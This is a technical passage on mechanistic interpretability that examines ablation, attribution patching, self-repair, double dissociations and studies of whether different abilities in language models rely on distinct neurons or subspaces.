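Exact ablation needs a separate run for every component on every input, which is too slow for millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies each component's difference in activation by the gradient, the slope of the output score at the original activation. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by the same product. *AtP* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component on a pair of prompts.

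The estimate is exact only if the score follows a straight line between the original activation and its replacement. Suppose a neuron's activation a affects the score only when it is above 1, so that the score is max(0, a − 1). Lowering a from 3 to 0 reduces the score by 2, but the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimated reduction is 3. Raising a from 0 to 3 increases the score by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated increase is zero.

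*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found an R² of only 0.27 between attribution patching's estimates and the exact effects, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two, and the estimate had the wrong sign for instructions that differed in direction. But the errors can be concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80 per cent of the error to four of them. It therefore makes sense to use attribution patching only to pick candidates, which researchers then ablate.

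### Necessary or sufficient

Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary, that is, whether the network does worse without it. Ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. In the toy network, R and A1 together are sufficient for addition, because the network still adds perfectly if A2 and C output zero. A1 isn't necessary, since A2 can do the same job. R is necessary but can't produce a sum by itself.

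Removing a component tests whether a particular trained network needs it, but another network might do without it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared ablating a component with retraining the network without it. In networks that label each item in a sequence, the two effects could differ about tenfold. This happened where the network rescaled activations using statistics from the whole sequence, because ablating the component also removed the information carried by those statistics.

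Circuit researchers usually test sufficiency. They ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = 100 × (F<sub>correct</sub> − F<sub>incorrect</sub>) / (M<sub>correct</sub> − M<sub>incorrect</sub>)

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the best-known circuit of this kind, which does the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit alone recovered 87 per cent of the full model's score for an answer. The median percentage rose well above 100 when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every word than when they ablated only at the positions that the circuit specifies.

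The circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50 + 200)/2, or 125 per cent. The real circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on some single prompts.

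Miller and colleagues argue that part of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the choice of ablation helps to define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and makes the connection look essential, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy and makes the connection look irrelevant. Neither result is wrong, because the two ablations define different tasks. For IOI, zero ablation tests which components produce the right name, including those that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, so it tests only which components pick the right one.

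### Single and double dissociations

Necessity for one task isn't specificity. For that, a researcher needs at least two tasks, and ideally two components. These invented accuracies come from a language model that scores 90 per cent on both tasks when intact:

| | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Component A ablated | 52% | 88% |
| Component B ablated | 89% | 47% |

The top row alone is a single dissociation. It might mean that A serves translation, or that both tasks use one general resource and translation needs more of it, so that any sizeable damage would harm translation first. The bottom row rules out the second explanation, because damage to B harms arithmetic and leaves translation alone. Together, the rows are a double dissociation, which *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) calls the "gold standard" for modularity and applies to subspaces.

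The toy network shows how researchers can miss a function or see specificity where there is none. Every ablation in this table is a zero ablation:

| Ablated | Addition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100% | 100% |
| A2 | 100% | 100% |
| A1 and A2 | 1% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 55% |
| R | 1% | 55% |

Someone who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither adder matters, although the network can't add with both removed. (The 1 per cent it still gets right is 0 + 0.) Someone who tests only addition will find that removing R does exactly as much damage as removing both adders, and may call R an addition module. Testing comparison as well shows that R serves both tasks. A network that always answers "no" is right for 55 of the 100 pairs, so the 55 per cent score on comparison doesn't show that the network can still compare.

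### Controls

The most basic control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components, preferably from the same layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 41 per cent, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6 per cent. The difference was much smaller in the syntactic agreement study, where mean ablation of the 1 per cent of units chosen for a grammatical rule reduced accuracy by 7.9 per cent on average, compared with 5.8 per cent for random units. Roughly three quarters of that drop would therefore be expected from ablating the same number of random units.

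Researchers should also match tasks for difficulty. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, and that this margin is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1. The model gets 95 per cent on an easy task and 75 per cent on a hard one. An ablation that lowers every margin by 0.5 reduces the easy-task score to 87 per cent and the hard-task score to 57. The hard task loses 18 points and the easy one only 8, although the damage is the same, so the component could be mistaken for one specific to the hard task.

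The number of components removed also affects whether the damage looks specific. Removing a small enough set harms no task, but as the set grows every task eventually suffers, so almost any candidate may look specific at some size in between. Results at several cut-offs show whether the specificity depends on a lucky choice of cut-off.

Finally, the data for choosing components should differ from the data for testing them. If 1,000 components have no effect and each is measured with a random error of one percentage point, the ten with the largest apparent effects will average more than 2.5 points on the data used to select them, and about zero on new data. The syntactic agreement study avoided this by choosing units on 500 pairs of sentences and testing them on another 500.

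### When later layers make up for the loss

Language models have something like the toy's spare adder. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution to the answer.

The study detected this compensation by comparing two measures. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with every other layer held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing one layer can also disrupt others, but in most layers it was smaller. This happened because a later attention layer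 contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so ablation would make a layer that added 1.0 to the logit appear to add only about 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, in several families of model and on ordinary text. They measured it as

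self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. For some tokens, removing a useful head even raised the score of the right answer.

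Part of the repair involves no other component taking over. Before a transformer reads off its answer, it divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains grows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may explain about 30 per cent of self-repair. Another reason to be wary of zero ablation is that it can change the length especially strongly.

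Researchers disagree about the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backups that become active when the main component fails. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three heads that mainly copy the right name in the IOI task reduces the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head with and without the main heads present, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are absent. In the toy network, the effect of ablating A2 would grow from 0 to 99 points once A1 was gone.

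This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure after removing other sets of three heads, matched to the main ones for depth and for the damage caused by removing them. The figure fell to 40 per cent, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general.

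Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 30 per cent of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 7. Ablating the first neuron removes its 10, but the later neuron then has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 7. It looks as if the network has repaired 3 of the 10 points, although the later neuron followed the same rule throughout.

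A dormant backup should do nothing until the main signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to any change in the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the change, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate ones, with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in those components. It doesn't rule out other smooth curves, and it covers only components chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

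*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports evidence for both accounts. As ten heads were removed from a small model one at a time, the suppression of the answer gradually faded and the backup response grew. But blocking only the direct signal from those heads to the backup heads produced almost no backup response. The backup heads must therefore react mostly to changes that reach them through other components.

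Components commonly oppose each other during normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, but Ahmad and colleagues found opposition there too. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it.

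The dispute affects what an ablation measures. If a counterweight is responsible, the fall of 7 accurately measures how much the output depends on the first neuron. If a dormant backup is responsible, a small fall hides a function that the component performs in the intact network. Either way, a lack of damage is weak evidence that a component has no function.

### From double dissociation to separate modules

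The inference from a double dissociation to two modules comes from the study of patients with brain damage. Written out in full, it needs these premises:

1. Ablating A harms task 1 much more than task 2, ablating B does the reverse, and neither result is just an extreme case from many attempts.
2. The difference doesn't arise because one task demands more of a resource that both share.
3. The ablated network works like the intact one with a part missing.
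4. The two tasks depend on two different functions, one each.
5. Only separate modules for those functions would produce this pattern.

It then concludes that A belongs to a module for the function behind task 1, and B to a module for the function behind task 2.

A double dissociation is hard to explain by differences in demand, as the translation example showed, but it can result from selective reporting. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and explained them as the tails of a bell curve. If 1,000 lesions each lower scores on both tasks by 20 points on average, with independent random variation (a standard deviation of 5 points), about two dozen will harm task 1 by at least 14 points more than task 2, and about as many will do the reverse. Someone who reports only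 one of each will appear to have found a double dissociation. Studies of single patients are especially vulnerable because nobody can repeat the injury, whereas a researcher with a neural network can run all 1,000 lesions and check whether the chosen two stand out.

Spoofing and self-repair give reason to doubt that an ablated network is simply the intact one with a part missing. Spoofing can add harm and self-repair can hide it, and either effect can be limited to one task.

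David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) challenges the link between tasks and functions. His network turned a word's spelling into its meaning, represented as a set of semantic features. Concrete words such as "table" had more features than abstract ones such as "truth". Feed-forward connections produced a first version of the meaning, and recurrent connections then cleaned it up over several steps. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that concrete words had more features to support one another, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Lesions to the feed-forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, and lesions to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete words.

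Both sets of connections process every word, although the usual reasoning would conclude that the network has one module for abstract words and another for concrete words. The location of the damage also didn't reliably predict the deficit in single cases, since some random lesions in either set produced the opposite deficit.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the same reasoning on a machine whose parts are all known. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, in some cases only *Donkey Kong* or only *Space Invaders*.

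One transistor from each of those last two groups gives a perfect double dissociation, but neither transistor is specific to a game. Both are parts of simple circuits such as adders, and presumably one game needed an operation that another didn't. The processor does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, but the lesions didn't reveal them because no game corresponds to a single module. Jonas and Kording accept that the method might have worked better if the processor had been repeating a single operation, and that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might have roughly separated functions. They don't regard such a separation as understanding the system, though.

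One defence of the inference is that a double dissociation supports separate modules, without proving they exist, when they explain it better than the available alternatives do. On this view, a counterexample shows only that such evidence can mislead. This is reasonable, but it means that researchers have to consider the alternatives each time. Nick Chater, a critic of the inference, reaches much the same conclusion. He holds that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

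Plaut's network also has two differently organised parts, and the lesions revealed a difference between them. His example therefore refutes the claim that there must be a module for each category of word, but not the weaker claim that the two damaged parts do different work. The microprocessor supports the same distinction, since its transistors have different roles. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) use models of spelling to argue that damage should be informative even about networks without strict boundaries between modules.

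Under the weaker claim, researchers must still work out what each part does, and further tasks can help. Someone who suspected that Plaut's network had a module for abstract words could train the network on abstract words with as many semantic features as concrete ones. If lesions to the feed-forward connections no longer harmed those words more than concrete ones, the original deficit would have depended on the number of features, not on abstractness.

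## Do different abilities in language models use different neurons?

A double dissociation is weak evidence if a researcher has tried many pairs of tasks and reports only the best. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every pairing of 46 tasks in six large language models. They conclude that four abilities rely on largely distinct sets of neurons: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (how everyday objects behave) and social reasoning (what people feel, believe or should do). They took these four domains from neuroscience, which associates each with its own network in the human brain.

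### How Han and colleagues found the neurons

Each task consists of pairs of closely matched problems with different right answers. For example, "132 - 129 =" becomes "130 - 129 =", which changes the answer from 3 to 1. A hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath becomes an iron chain dropped into a swimming pool, which changes the answer from "floats" to "sinks". In a social task, someone who has just won a competition becomes someone who has just lost it. In a language task, a plural subject becomes singular, which changes the verb.

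Han and colleagues kept a task for a model only if the model got both members of a pair right at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Average accuracy was between 81 and 85 per cent in all four domains, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

Han and colleagues then scored every feed-forward neuron by attribution patching, at the last token before the answer, and kept the top 0.1 per cent for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. After comparing these sets, they ablated each one while the model worked on the other tasks, replacing its activations with those from the other member of the pair. For example, when the model was answering the question about the duck, the neurons chosen for subtraction received the activations they would have had for the chain. The averages leave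 out each set's effect on its own task, so they never tested neurons on the data they had used to choose them.

### Overlap and damage

Two tasks from the same domain shared about 23 per cent of their neurons, and two tasks from different domains about 6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random sets. These shares are calculated from the average Jaccard indices, which were 12.9 per cent within domains and 3.0 per cent between them. When two sets are the same size, an index of J means that they share 2J/(1 + J) of their members.

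Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy on another task by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the figures for each domain, with the overlaps converted into shares.

| Domain (tasks) | Neurons shared with a task in the same domain | Neurons shared with a task in another domain | Own neurons ablated: loss on own domain | Own neurons ablated: loss on other domains | Others' neurons ablated: loss on this domain |
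|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal (20) | 25% | 6% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (8) | 18% | 2% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical (9) | 23% | 9% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social (9) | 16% | 6% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Ablating the neurons for either language or reasoning hardly affects the other ability. Social reasoning shows the weakest result. Ablating its own neurons impaired it more than ablating other neurons did, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146).

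The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, still much larger than the loss in other domains, which would be 2.4 points.

The same pattern appeared in all six models, which come from four families. Han and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups based only on which neurons the tasks shared. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the four domains was 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

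### What the controls rule out

The test problems themselves might produce the pattern, whatever the model does with them. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. It got both answers right for 77 per cent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in each reasoning domain. Its reasoning scores were worse than guessing because it tended to prefer the same answer for both members of a pair. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant.

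So the problems alone don't create three separate reasoning domains in every network. But attribution patching has little to measure when a model prefers the same answer to both versions of a problem, so this control provides little evidence about how GPT-2 is organised. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, as well as ability.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to the meaning of whole sentences. The best measure reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for neuron overlap. Sharing a domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for each kind of similarity.

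These measures compared only the prompts, so similar answers could still explain some of the overlap. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, so arithmetic tasks could share neurons that promote digits or number words. This can't be the whole explanation, because sums written in digits shared neurons with sums written out in words. Format might matter more in physical reasoning, where seven of the nine tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a third to complete.

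The amount of damage depends heavily on the ablation method. Han and colleagues compared three methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the percentage-point loss on the neurons' own domain, then on other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Values from the other problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
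| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is still greater within the domain in every cell, which is good evidence that the specificity is real. But mean ablation of a physical task's neurons lowers performance on other physical tasks by less than 2 points. The main method does much more damage because it steers the model towards a wrong answer, so the drop it causes doesn't measure how badly the model does without these neurons. Other neurons presumably carry much of the same information, or make up for its loss.

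The number of neurons matters too. The overlaps in the next table are averages over the six models, and the losses come from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept per task | Jaccard index, same domain | Jaccard index, other domains | Index expected by chance | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
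| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only 2.6 of the 10.2 per cent overlap in the bottom row. At that cut-off, two tasks from different domains share nearly a fifth of their neurons, and ablating one task's neurons lowers performance in other domains by almost 17 points. The separation is therefore sharp only among the highest-ranked neurons.

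### Machinery that every task might share

Comparing matched pairs also misses some neurons completely, because a neuron that is equally active on both problems scores zero. A neuron that responds to any subtraction would be equally active on "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", so the method would miss it however much the model's answers depend on it. It would also miss a neuron that responds to any English text. A component involved in all 46 tasks would show up only if it carried the detail that differs between the two problems.

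None of the controls resolves this objection. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the other problem does nothing if the two values are the same. Mean and zero ablation would disturb such a neuron, but Han and colleagues applied them only to neurons they had already chosen using the pairs. The controls with GPT-2 and with similar prompts test whether the four groups are genuine, not whether the method has missed something they share. Scoring neurons only at the last token could miss more of what the groups share, because the model processes earlier words at earlier positions.

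The study therefore supports the claim that the neurons that most strongly steer the model from one answer to another differ between domains, but not the broader claim that each domain has separate machinery.

Han and colleagues found language neurons in the early layers, unlike the other three kinds, and suggest that these neurons parse the text for reasoning neurons in later layers. If the model relied on them for parsing, ablating them should also harm reasoning, but it lowered reasoning scores by less than half a point. Other components must therefore supply the parsed text. Finding them would require a different comparison, such as one between real sentences and meaningless text.

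### Neurons that respond to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then picked the 1 per cent of units whose activity was most reliably greater for the sentences. These units are entries in the vector that each layer passes to the next, not neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

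Setting the chosen units to zero severely damaged all ten models tested this way. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model repeated the word "fool". Ablating the same number of random units usually left the sentence intact. Ablating even the top 0.125 per cent clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

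AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task posed in words, whereas ablating the language neurons of Han and colleagues leaves reasoning almost untouched. The two comparisons pick out different units, which may explain the apparent conflict. A unit that helps the model process any meaningful text will distinguish sentences from invented words, but will score zero on a pair of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found part of the shared machinery that Han and colleagues' matched pairs miss.

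Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a less interesting explanation for the ablation results. A few outlier neurons are very active on all text, and their activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Searching for large differences in activity is likely to find these neurons, and removing them harms every ability. The random controls don't rule this out, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them from the units left over after choosing the language units. If the outliers were among the language units, no control set contained them. The ablation results therefore show that the model needs these units, but not that it needs them specifically for language.

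The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning units by comparing stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Ablating the chosen units had the expected effect in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning. The negative results are weak evidence that the other models lack specialised units. Hard and easy sums both need arithmetic, so comparing them may cancel out much of the activity they share. The social comparison used only ten stories of each kind, and taking the top 1 per cent of units selects the same number even if none has a real preference.

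Later work found more serious problems with these comparisons. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, five of which also process images. Ablating units chosen for mathematics often harmed social reasoning more than ablating units chosen for social reasoning did. Sometimes ablating the least active units did more damage than ablating the most active ones. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reported somewhat more favourable results. In 20 models, ablating units chosen for social reasoning produced no credible drop on linguistic benchmarks, which the paper interprets as mild evidence that these units have a special role.

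### Is there a part for grammar?

Language may be too broad to treat as a single ability. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) divides English grammar into 67 phenomena. For each phenomenon, it identifies the 1 per cent of units that best distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

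The search was reliable. Two independent halves of the data for the same phenomenon gave sets that shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues randomly labelled grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the sets shared 1.03 per cent of their units, about what chance would produce. The search therefore doesn't return the same outlier units regardless of the comparison, although a stronger contrast, such as sentences against invented words, could still select them.

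They measured overlap as a share of the chosen units, not as a Jaccard index, so their figures can be compared directly with the shares in the first table. Most grammatical phenomena shared few units, and agreement was the main exception. Pairs of tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this dog", "these dogs") shared 69 per cent of their units on average, and pairs of tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40 per cent. Different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other grammatical phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top set for all 67 phenomena.

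This affects how we should read the language results in Han and colleagues' study. Five of their eight language tasks test agreement, and a sixth, which asks for the plural or singular of an invented noun, also depends on number. Two language tasks share 18 per cent of their neurons, which is within the range for different kinds of agreement. The units aren't the same kind, so the match could be a coincidence. But the "language" neurons may mainly serve agreement, and a wider range of grammatical tasks might split the language group.

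Even the agreement units may not be purely grammatical. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also looked for units that respond when one noun or verb replaces another of similar length and frequency without breaking grammar rules. This set overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues stress that this is less than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is more than the overlap between the agreement units and those for other grammatical phenomena.

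The study's causal evidence is also more limited. Ablating a phenomenon's units by setting them to zero lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. The study doesn't report how ablating one phenomenon's units affected accuracy on the others. It therefore shows shared and separate selectivity, and gives some evidence that the units are necessary, but doesn't establish that their effects are specific to one phenomenon.

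Units for the same job can also differ between languages. In one multilingual model, Russian and English shared an average of 10 per cent of their units for agreement, while Chinese and English shared only 2 per cent. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* adds causal evidence on languages as a whole. When neurons were ranked by gradient times activation, ablating those chosen for Chinese harmed the model's Chinese more than its English in all 17 models.

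### Running one task with another task's circuit

All these ablations test only whether units are necessary for a task. Hanna and colleagues came closer to testing whether units are sufficient. They asked whether formal linguistic abilities, such as grammar and word meaning, use different circuits from functional ones, such as recalling facts or keeping track of objects in a story.

The study covered ten tasks, five of each kind, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers ranked the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the full model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on every other connection with those from a problem with a different answer. The resulting circuits contained between 0.7 and 3 per cent of all connections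 on average.

The circuits for two tasks overlapped little, whether both tasks were formal, both were functional, or there was one of each. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for the other pairs, which means the circuits shared about 26 per cent of the average circuit for two formal tasks and 20 per cent for the others. Two simple tasks without ordinary language, symbolic arithmetic and copying random tokens, also overlapped a little with the formal tasks, so the overlap between formal and functional tasks can't come only from most functional problems being written in sentences.

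Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks. Hanna and colleagues call the connections shared by all the circuits an "MLP backbone" (an MLP is a feed-forward block). The backbone accounted for at least half of each circuit, but removing it from the comparison lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. It is evidence of shared mechanisms, but it may not do the same thing in every task, because each block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks may use different ones.

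Hanna and colleagues ran each task using another task's circuit and measured the circuit's faithfulness. On their scale, 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than when every connection carries activations from the wrong problem. The median was 0.11 between different formal tasks and 0.14 between different functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks.

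An algorithm that grouped tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional ones, whereas groupings based on overlap had mixed the two. Hanna and colleagues prefer the scores to a simple count of shared connections because sharing a few important connections can matter more than sharing many unimportant ones. Even so, a score of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the formal tasks don't run on one interchangeable grammar circuit.

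### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different amounts of the network. Han and colleagues' main results cover the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, whereas Hanna and colleagues kept enough connections to do most of the task. When Han and colleagues widened their cut-off to 5 per cent, their indices were 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. These are close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks, although neurons and connections aren't directly comparable. Both results fit a network in which abilities have some specialised neurons among those with the highest scores and share much more among the rest.

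The choice of tasks also matters, because a domain will look more unified if researchers fill it with close variants. Nine of Han and colleagues' 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and several of these differ only in whether the sum has two or three numbers, or uses words or digits. Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that had less in common, and found no especially high overlap between symbolic arithmetic and judging which of two years is later. Overlap was higher between their more similar tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which had an index of 0.43.

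The effect of model size is harder to judge. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and suggested that larger ones might be more specialised. The six models of Han and colleagues are larger and do show separate kinds of reasoning, but Jamaa and colleagues still got unreliable results in a group that included models of up to 90 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't make the comparisons borrowed from neuroscience reliable. Han and colleagues tested nothing between GPT-2 small and a model with 24 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results at what size the reasoning domains separate, or whether size matters once a model can do the tasks. Applying their method to the smaller models that Hanna and colleagues used, on tasks those models can solve, would help separate the effect of size from that of method.

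## Can functions be separate when single neurons are not?

Most of the ablations described so far removed whole neurons or larger parts. But two functions can share every neuron in a layer and still be separable, because a later layer can read a weighted mix of neurons as easily as a single one. Suppose two neurons hold two quantities, a and b, in this form:

n<sub>1</sub> = (a + b)/√2 and n<sub>2</sub> = (a − b)/√2

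The next layer recovers a as (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and b as (n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub>)/√2. If a is 6 and b is 2, ablation has these effects:

| Set to zero | a, as recovered | b, as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 2 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 6 | 0 |

Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 subtracts a/√2 from both neurons, leaving b/√2 and −b/√2, which depend only on b. Ablating either neuron corrupts both a and b, so someone who ablated only neurons would conclude that this network has no separate parts for them.

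### How much rearranging does it take?

Saha, Bergen and Khosla, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how far one has to rearrange a layer's activity before two functions come apart. They multiply the vector of activations h by a matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z<sub>A</sub>, z<sub>B</sub>, z<sub>rest</sub>]

The first block is for function A, the second for function B, and the third holds everything else. Ablating A means setting z<sub>A</sub> to zero and using Q<sup>−1</sup> to turn the result back into ordinary activations.

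They compare three families of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. An orthogonal matrix rotates the activity and preserves all lengths and angles, which is enough for the example above. An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the activity. Each family includes the one before it.

Shearing matters when the network stores two functions along directions that aren't at right angles. Suppose neuron 1 holds a + 0.8b and neuron 2 holds 0.6b, so that a lies along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6). A rotation produces only perpendicular blocks. If it assigns (1, 0) to a, it must assign (0, 1) to b, and removing the (0, 1) component makes the next layer read a + 0.8b instead of a. No single rotation makes it possible to remove a without affecting b and also remove b without affecting a. A general invertible matrix does, because it can use a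 and b themselves as coordinates.

This freedom also introduces distortion, which Saha and colleagues limit through the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any direction. The condition number is 1 for a rotation and 3 for the example. A very large value would allow the search to magnify tiny differences in activity.

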